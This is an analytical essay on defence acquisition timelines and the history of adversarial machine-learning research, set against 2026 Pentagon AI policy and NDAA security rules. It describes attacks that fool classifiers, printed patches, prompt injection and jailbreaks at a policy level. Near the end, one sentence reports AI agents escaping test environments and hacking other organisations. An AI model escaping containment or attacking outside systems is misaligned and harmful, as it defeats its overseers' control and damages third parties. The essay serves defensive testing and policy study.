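The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, measures the second half of the path from laboratory to field, from the start of a programme to "initial operational capability". This is the point at which a weapon is usable in its most basic form. Usually, some units have received it by then and can operate and maintain it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes, including 75 that the department classes as major.

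Of the 75 major programmes, 43 had reached this point, after an average of 11 years. Another 17 had not yet reached it and were expected to take an average of 12 years and 5 months. The remaining 15 had either no date or a classified one.

The 12-year figure is probably too low. It comes from the programmes' own forecasts, and six programmes were still working out a new date, most of them after long delays. In the detailed part of its review, GAO found that only two programmes had officially postponed first capability by more than a year, but eight others had delayed the tests or decisions leading up to it. A programme that postpones its final tests by a year but keeps its delivery date may have a delay it has not yet reported.

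Some programmes of the 1960s were much quicker. According to Project Hindsight, the C-141 cargo aircraft entered service in October 1964, three and a half years after the Air Force contract. The navigation satellite took about six years from a serious proposal to the first operational satellite. Both were successful projects chosen for a study of useful research, so they show that development could take less than a decade, but not how long it typically took.

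| Study | What it examined | Counted from | Counted to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight, directed basic research | Research found in 20 military systems | First idea | Use in a system's development | About 9 years |
| Project Hindsight, undirected basic research | The same systems | First idea | Use in a system's development | 20 years or more for some events |
| Sherwin and Isenson | The same project | Highly applied research | Useful part of a larger system | Often 5 to 10 years |
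| GAO, completed | 43 major programmes | Programme start | First capability | 11 years on average |
| GAO, unfinished | 17 major programmes | Programme start | Expected first capability | Over 12 years on average |

### Why it takes so long

The annual budget cycle delays projects. The US financial year starts in October, and the Pentagon spends many months preparing each request before Congress considers it. If a laboratory shows in December 2026 that a method works, the method will probably be too late for the fiscal 2028 request. Unless a manager could divert funds from something else, the project would then have to wait until at least October 2028 for money, 22 months after the laboratory result.

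Budget timing can also distort decisions. According to a summary of another 2026 GAO report by the legislative information service Legis1, programmes must secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need. Managers then have a reason to commit the money quickly, in case the department moves it to another programme. In the example given, GAO found that the Army's augmented-reality headset for soldiers had yet to deliver an operational capability after three acquisition efforts over eight years.

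A second delay comes from the funding gap between a laboratory and a programme. In Project Hindsight, the median technology event cost the Defense Department about $45,000 at the prices of the time. Taking an idea from its first demonstration to readiness for use cost an average of 15 times as much, which would be $675,000 for the median event. This work can go unfunded because a research office may consider its job done after the demonstration, while a programme manager with a deadline may refuse to pay until the method is ready.

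Sometimes another agency pays for the research a weapon needs. DARPA's Tankbreaker programme promoted an anti-tank missile with an infrared imaging seeker and paid to design the detector arrays the seeker would need. Lyons and colleagues credit DARPA with a significant part in the Javelin missile that followed. Project Hindsight suggested another solution, letting the manager of a weapon project also control some of the research money.

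Officials slow a programme when they fix its requirements too early. GAO describes how the department sets detailed requirements, cost and schedule before design begins, then judges the programme by how closely it keeps to them. The finished weapon can meet every requirement and still be out of date. If the Army specified in 2027 that a vehicle must resist the printed patches known at the time, and the programme took GAO's average of 11 years, the first units would get that protection in 2038. Opponents would have had those 11 years to design other patches. GAO recommends starting with a basic version that users find valuable, then adding to it as they report problems.

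Testing takes time even when everything works, and a failure adds more because engineers have to find the cause, correct it and repeat the test, perhaps after waiting for a test range or a prototype. GAO lists software faults and poor test results among the reasons for delay. If someone publishes an attack before delivery that beats a tested defence, the Army has to either run another round of tests or accept a vehicle with a known weakness.

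Integration means making all the parts work together, so the slowest part can delay the whole system. If a vehicle needs 20 new components, and each independently has a 95% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all 20 will be ready on time is only 36%. A robust vision network may therefore go unused for years after it is finished while engineers work on the engine or the radio.

Immature technologies lengthen delays. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and early production, intended to take no more than five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, meaning below readiness level 7 (or level 6 for satellites). Some were at level 3 or 4. The Army's XM30 infantry vehicle programme did not identify its critical technologies until seven years after it joined the route, and several then proved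 immature. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter programme entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or above and reached full production within five years.

GAO uses such cases to argue that programmes should start only with mature technology. The advice is sound, but the comparison somewhat overstates its benefit. The F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that the Air Force has flown for decades, so it would probably have been quicker anyway. Maturing a technology before the programme starts also takes time, which GAO doesn't count. A programme could cut its official duration from 11 years to seven by doing four more years of work beforehand, without getting the weapon to soldiers any sooner.

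Contracting adds delay when a company promises something that nobody knows how to make. In at least three of Hindsight's cases, the C-141 and the Bullpup and Lance missiles, officials began development after being assured that the necessary knowledge was available, but the dates of the events showed that it was not. Fixed-price contracts are especially unsuitable in such cases because the company must price inventions it hasn't made. The two sea mines did better with a prototype stage, which let the developers solve most of the hard problems before production.

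Small research contracts also face delays. The wait for DARPA's SABER awards was about three months, which is short compared with an 11-year programme but equal to a sixth of the length of an 18-month study.

### Studies that count only the successes

Project Hindsight studied research that was "known unequivocally to have been utilized". That selection suited a study of how useful research reaches weapons, but the results can't show how often research becomes useful.

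Suppose 100 projects to protect vehicle detectors start in the same year. Ten reach use, after 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 14, 17 and 20 years, and the other 90 never do. A researcher who traces the ten successes will correctly report a median of nine years. But for a funder choosing a project at the start, the chance that it will ever reach use is one in ten, and the chance that it will do so within nine years is one in 20. The whole group has no median time to use, because more than half of the projects never reach it.

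The date of the study also affects the measured lag. If the researcher did the work in year 12, only seven projects would have succeeded by then, with a median of seven years, and the slower successes would look like failures. Hindsight's window, which ran back from finished weapons, creates the same problem. It is particularly serious for a young field. A study done today of defences against adversarial examples could measure the lag only for those that were fielded fastest.

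Hindsight's cost figures give a rough idea of how much research its method left out. Its final report estimated that the events behind the 20 systems had cost about $600 million, including the work to make them ready for use. The department had spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology from 1945 to 1963. Much of the other 94% will have served other weapons or trained the people who designed them. Some of it must have led nowhere, but the study could not measure how much.

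GAO's averages have a similar gap because they leave out cancelled programmes, which never reach first capability. During the latest review, the Army ended its M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two after more than five years. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years and $7 billion.

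A funder would learn more from a study that followed every grant awarded in a given year and recorded how many had led to technology that was used within 5, 10 and 15 years. Fountain's count of 181 university projects was close to this, but it was done too early to show how many would eventually lead to something used.

### Why the stages do not add up

Hindsight's nine years for directed research and GAO's 11 years for a programme add up to a 20-year wait for soldiers only if the programme began when the research ended.

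Development of a weapon often begins before the research it uses is finished. In Project Hindsight, 41% of the events for the Lance missile and 60% of those for the second Minuteman occurred after development had started. The total time therefore depends on when development starts as well as on how long each stage takes. Suppose that research on a robust detector ran for nine years, from 2016 to 2025, and that the Army started an 11-year vehicle programme in 2021. The two would overlap by four years, and the first usable vehicles would come in 2032, 16 years after the research began. If the Army waited until 2028 to start the programme, the first vehicles would come in 2039, 23 years after the research began.

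Overlap is also risky. Hindsight found that projects that had skipped the earlier prototype stage had about three times as many unsolved problems at the start of full development. The Army saves several years if the late research succeeds, but if it fails, the engineers may have to redesign the vehicle to do without the missing part.

The two averages also cover different kinds of equipment. Hindsight's comes from missiles, mines and other equipment of the 1950s and 1960s, and GAO's from programmes that include nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Finding the average time from first idea to first unit would require following the same set of projects throughout.

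### How far the figures apply to software

Only one of Hindsight's 20 systems was itself a computer, an artillery calculator whose main memory held 8,192 words. The programmes GAO reviewed contain far more software, but most also involve a ship, an aircraft, a missile or a satellite. Even a neural network protected against deception that arrives as a software upgrade needs funding, testing, integration into the existing system and someone with the authority to install it.

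OCX shows that software can be slow to deliver, since most of the programme's difficulty lay in software. In 2019 GAO found that its developers were not taking user feedback into account, which left a growing list of unsolved problems. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that the department had struggled to move away from a purchasing process designed for hardware. He told the department to prefer a separate process for the software in its weapons, with shorter requirements documents and regular contact with users. GAO still finds that the department has trouble delivering software quickly.

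How well the hardware figures apply to a defence against deception depends on whether it needs new equipment. An adversarially trained network can run on the same computer as before, so the long average delays are a poor guide to how soon it could be fielded. Randomised smoothing runs the network many times for each picture, which could require a faster processor, more power and more cooling. A defence that compares a camera with lidar needs a lidar. Adding such equipment to a vehicle that lacks it brings the delays of an ordinary hardware programme, even though the researchers published only an algorithm.

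## The dated history of this research, set against the pace of AI fielding

Research on deceiving learning systems is more than 20 years old. Comparing its timeline with the dates when the armed forces adopted learning systems is one way to check the common fear that protection will arrive too late.

### Spam filters in 2004

Spammers were deceiving learning systems long before anyone attacked a deep network. Early spam filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words to their messages and splitting suspicious words with punctuation. Whenever the filter makers caught up, the spammers found new tricks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this contest as a game in which each side has costs and rewards.

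The filter gives each word a score, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ordinary mail, and adds them up. The spammer looks for the easiest set of changes that brings the total below the filter's threshold. If a message is 6 points over and the words most typical of ordinary mail take off half a point each, he has to add about a dozen. He gives up if the changes would take more effort than getting the message through is worth. An attack on a linear image classifier uses the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of words.

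Dalvi and colleagues worked out how a filter should best respond to such a spammer and tested the method on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a filter adjusted this way missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the adjusted filter missed 164.

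The test favoured the adjusted filter because the researchers had built it around the spammer's exact costs and the kind of change he would make. They also let both sides keep adapting for several rounds. Under the heaviest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. The spammer dropped his favourite words when the filter began to treat them as suspicious, then went back to them once it treated them as innocent again.

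Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field from this work, though NIST dates it from a theoretical paper of 1988. They complain that researchers who began attacking deep networks around 2014 often rediscovered what the spam researchers already knew. They also describe a real contest between spammers and filter makers. In 2005 spammers began hiding their text inside pictures. Filter makers responded with a list of known spam pictures and with software that reads text in images. The spammers then covered the text with random noise to defeat that software, and the filter makers trained classifiers to recognize spam pictures by their appearance.

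Most of that exchange took a few years. Filter makers could probably respond that quickly because they ran the filters themselves, saw failures every day and could change the software whenever they liked. An army that buys a sealed detector from a contractor and uses it in wartime has none of these advantages.

### From the first papers to a call for field tests

Dalvi and colleagues' spam paper names no defence funding, but it mentions aerial surveillance of camouflaged targets as a similar contest. The table covers the later history.

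| Date | Event | Years since August 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Spam filtering as a game | 0 |
| 2013 | Gradient-based attacks on neural networks | about 9 |
| 2014 | Fast gradient sign method, from Google | about 10 |
| November 2015 | Attack on deep networks with an Army co-author | 11 |
| July 2017 | Stickered stop sign | 13 |
| February 2019 | DARPA's call for GARD proposals | 14½ |
| December 2021 | Public release of GARD's tools | 17 |
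| March 2024 | Report that some tools had gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | 19½ |
| March 2025 | DARPA's call for field assessments under SABER | 20½ |

About ten or eleven years passed between the first gradient-based attacks on neural networks and the 2024 handover. That is close to the figure usually credited to officials, but the period ends when one Pentagon office received software from another part of the department. The defence programme, GARD, moved faster. DARPA released its tools 34 months after calling for proposals, and news of the handover came 61 months after the call.

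DARPA issued the call only a year and a half after the stop-sign paper. Its announcement of the programme described the deceived system as machine learning "used by a self-driving car", though the car in the experiment had only carried a phone. DARPA did not ask for tests on military machines until seven years and seven months after the paper.

None of these intervals ends in fielding, so the lag from publication to fielding is still unknown. If no unit has received a protected system, the lag is already 22 years counted from the spam paper and about 13 counted from the first attacks on neural networks. But a contractor may already have fielded a detector trained on adversarial examples without disclosing that training, in which case outsiders cannot date the fielding.

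Some of the research has reached official test software. JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes a selection of attacks and defences from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, packaged for the Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability with a front end for people who write little code. According to DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's test programme made the package for defence uses such as drones and surveillance. This may be the closest the research has publicly come to routine military use, although the package is a tool for testers, and a drone that fails is no safer until its network is changed.

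This research received little money in its early years. In September 2019 Jason Matheny, founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that less than 1% of spending on AI development went to vulnerabilities of this kind (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). DARPA seems to have spent a larger share. It told DefenseScoop that it had invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018, or over $300 million a year, and GARD's $10 million request for 2024 would be about 3% of that annual figure.

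### The adoption of learning systems

The Pentagon set up its Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, in April 2017. The team was to use machine learning to quickly make sense of large amounts of data from many sources. Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, call it "an opportunity lost" that the Pentagon did not explicitly tell the team to find out how an enemy might deceive its software.

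The criticism is fair. When Maven began, researchers had been attacking deep networks for over three years, and an Army scientist had co-written one of the main papers, though the stop-sign paper was still three months away. DARPA called for defences 22 months after Maven began.

Waltzman and Szayna open with a story in which a tank brigade's vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, and the crews kill six of their own soldiers. They based it on a real event in which the tanks had no computer vision and people made the mistake. It is therefore fair to judge a new system by whether it would err more often than those people did.

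More recently, the department has bought general-purpose models. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies in 2025. It then planned to give a tool called GenAI.mil to millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. It left out Anthropic, which was disputing limits on military use with the department.

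### The 2026 policy on speed

The Department of War (2026) set out its current AI strategy on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. Seven leading projects had six months to give users a first demonstration. He writes that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...".

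Hegseth's position on testing is less clear. He orders the department to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, contracting, hiring, test and evaluation, and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Since he plainly wants more data sharing and hiring, he may also want more testing, with fewer obstacles. But the final phrase makes testing sound like one of the obstacles. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he used similar wording and said the department was "blowing up these barriers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not set by law.

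The public text calls for secure data centres and the secure development of AI agents but does not cover enemies who deceive a model, although a classified annex may. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which received some of GARD's tools, must meet the 30-day target. Hegseth told the office to measure speed of deployment, use, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models. He did not ask it to measure how well models resist attack.

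### What Congress requires

Congress had addressed security three weeks earlier, in the defence act for fiscal 2026. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the defence secretary to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security and report to the armed services committees on the gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) also lists Section 1533, which sets up a team to assess AI models, and Section 1507, which stops the secretary from abolishing certain cyber red teams without first giving Congress a formal certification. The table compares the main deadlines, with those for Section 1533 taken from WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

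| Origin | What the department must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 memorandum | Put the latest commercial models into use | 30 days after public release |
| Section 1512 | Adopt a security policy for AI | 16 June 2026 |
| Section 1512 | Report to Congress on security gaps | 31 August 2026 |
| Section 1533 | Set up a team to assess models | June 2026 |
| Section 1533 | Finish a framework with testing procedures and security requirements | June 2027 |

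If a company released a new model every three months, the department could put five of them into use between the memorandum and the deadline for the testing framework. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties, because they are law. But the department will decide how demanding the tests are, and the legal affairs site Lawfare suggests that the framework might emphasize safety less than the text of the act implies.

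Section 1512 of the law lists tampering with models, prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), copying models and attacks on suppliers. It does not list altered physical objects, such as a patterned sheet on a truck. The list is open-ended, so the department could add them, but an official who worked through it item by item would protect a chatbot and overlook altered objects.

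U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Department to write contractor security rules that cover poisoned data and "adversarial tampering", and to weigh their benefits against any slowing of AI development. Where feasible, the rules should extend the department's existing cybersecurity scheme for contractors. The department was studying industry's comments on a reform of that scheme in September, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026), and Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* reports that the department had halted the scheme's next phase.

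Vincent describes a Senate bill of October 2026 that would require companies with AI contracts of $100 million or more to report stolen model weights within 72 hours and serious weaknesses within seven days. Kirsten Gillibrand, one of its two sponsors, said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". A House Armed Services Committee draft for fiscal 2027 has one section on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and another on deploying models rapidly.

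### Ground robots in 2026

Ground robots have come more slowly than chatbots. In April 2026 a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used robots to break through a mock enemy defence at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Welch (2026), in *Preparing for the future fight*, reports that soldiers sent in dozens of drones they had built themselves, some to attack bunkers and others to drop smoke. Two ground robots then brought up 13-kilogram charges to clear mined wire. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands the brigade, said the machines "absolutely did what we asked". Welch does not mention a trained network steering the robots. If soldiers steered them by remote control, a printed pattern designed to fool a neural network would not have affected the robots.

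In DARPA's mid-October trial at Fort Knox, Kentucky, four autonomous vehicles worked as a team to search rolling country and to detect, track and engage simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. A human operator had to approve any engagement. That rule should stop a deceived network from opening fire by itself, but it would not help if the network failed to notice an enemy vehicle.

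The department also planned a demonstration of commercial ground robots that month at Camp Grafton, North Dakota. It aimed to add such robots to an online marketplace that already serves drone buyers (Harper, 2026, *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*). Officials wanted robots that avoid obstacles on their own, and soldiers were to judge how usable and effective the robots were. Harper mentions no plan for anyone to try to fool them. The best performers might then be invited to bid for a prototype contract, so even a fast purchase would begin after the trial.

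Armies are also connecting more of these machines. *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) describes Operation Jailbreak, in which companies broke into one another's systems between May and August to make them exchange data. Despite its name, the project was not about deceiving AI models. The connections could help an army check one machine's camera against another's, but they could also spread a false detection to every machine in the network.

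### Does protection come too late?

According to one argument, protection will come too late because armed forces now field learning systems within months, while research on protecting them takes a decade. A drone with a five-year service life would therefore be retired before its protection was ready. Waltzman and Szayna made an early version of this argument in 2019, when they warned of a "rush to implement and field insecure systems".

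"Within months" fairly describes how the department wants to adopt commercial software, although the 30-day rule is a target rather than a measured result. The phrase fits poorly for large weapons, which take 11 years on average from programme start to first capability, and for ground robots, which were still in trials in late 2026. Small drones fall in between. At its briefing for SABER bidders, DARPA said that forces were already using AI-enabled drones and gun turrets "without knowing the risks", and took its examples from the war in Ukraine. The timing mismatch is therefore real for language models and small drones, and much smaller for the tanks and trucks of the 2030s.

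The ten-year figure for research covers both partial and general protection. It is far too long for partial protection, because the 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method already included adversarial training, which any developer could have copied the next day. The figure may be too short for general protection, which still does not exist 22 years after the spam paper.

Attackers are often not ready, which the argument also overlooks. RAND's printed patches had an effect only at short range, and most attacks on production cars failed. Frequent updates could make attacks harder still. Suppose an attacker needs 60 days to copy a network and print a pattern. If the army replaces the network every 30 days, the attacker is always targeting an old version, whereas with yearly replacement the pattern works for ten months.

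Updates help less than this suggests, because a pattern that fools one version often fools the next, especially if the developer trained both on similar data. The 30-day target is for commercial models and may never apply to the network inside a cheap drone. And an enemy who uses a cardboard box or a camouflage net doesn't need to wait for research.

Open-source tools are available to an army at once, as defenders of the current pace can point out, but the army also needs people who know how to use them and a commander who will act on the results. Anyone, including the enemy, has been able to download GARD's test bed since 2021 without approval from an acquisition programme.

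Testing can start before anyone has a finished defence. Biggio and Roli urge designers to simulate attacks before a system goes into use, instead of waiting for real ones. They describe two hypothetical classifiers, the more accurate of which loses its lead as the attack gets stronger. Suppose one detector is right 95% of the time normally and 20% under attack, while another is right 90% of the time normally and 60% under attack. A buyer who tests only on ordinary pictures will choose the first, but may choose the second after also simulating an attack, and so get much better protection without any new research.

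The Army is doing something similar with software agents meant to defend its networks. An Army official, Wayne Sok, told a conference in August 2026 that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) lists the safeguards the Army wants from bidders, including a full record of every action, a switch that stops pending actions within seconds, and a way to undo what an agent has done. Engineers can build these safeguards now, and they limit the damage a deceived agent can do, but they don't make the agent harder to deceive.

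All of this assumes that the research applies to the systems in use. Much of the evidence on deception comes from image classifiers and detectors of the late 2010s, while the department is now buying language models and agents. A defence designed for faint changes to a photograph does nothing about instructions hidden in a web page, so the relevant research on protecting agents may have started only recently, which makes the timing problem worse. But the older attacks may also be less effective against newer models, in which case the old results exaggerate the danger.

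There is some evidence that the basic weakness has survived. Printed patches disabled robot arms run by 2026-era research models, and developers who build guards for AI agents have gone back to adversarial training. To settle the question, someone would have to run the same physical attacks on both a 2019 detector and the models the department now buys.

### Which delays are worth keeping

Some of the delay in this history produced no new knowledge. GARD's tools had been public for 27 months when DARPA's Matt Turek said that some of them had gone to the Pentagon office best placed to spread them. Part of that delay is excusable, since the office did not exist until 2022 and the GARD teams were still working on the tools. DARPA could probably also have started its field tests with a small trial well before 2025, as RAND did with a Jeep and a drone.

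Warnings could also spread faster. Waltzman and Szayna recall that the United States set up its first computer emergency response team within weeks of the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in November 1988. They wanted such teams to handle attacks on machine learning too, and they wanted a confidential way to report weaknesses. The House draft that included a reporting programme came more than six years after their proposal. A reporting system needs no mathematical breakthrough, and it would help people notice that an attack has taken place, the step for which RAND could not estimate a time.

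Delay in fielding the machines themselves also carries risk. Bell called the breach "the most dangerous point in a fight for an infantry battalion". If a robot can clear the wire, soldiers keep doing that job during any year spent perfecting the robot's resistance to printed patterns. A robot that an enemy can sometimes fool may still be the better choice, particularly if nobody is near it when it fails.

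Testing is different because it produces information the army cannot get any other way. An army that had fielded the thirteen defences researchers later broke would have relied on protection that did not work. Physical trials need real weather, dust and distance, so computers cannot speed them up. Recent accidents with AI agents also support caution. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Sok called one of these cases, in which an OpenAI model attacked the company Hugging Face, a "reality check", and noted that nobody had intended it.

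The longer the army will use a model, the more testing is reasonable. Three months of test attacks on a detector that will serve for five years delay it by 5% of its working life, which seems acceptable. Three months would be far too long for a commercial model that the department plans to replace within 30 days of the next release. For such models, testers could run a fixed set of automated attacks overnight on every new version and run the slow physical trials only when the camera, the vehicle or the model's task changes.
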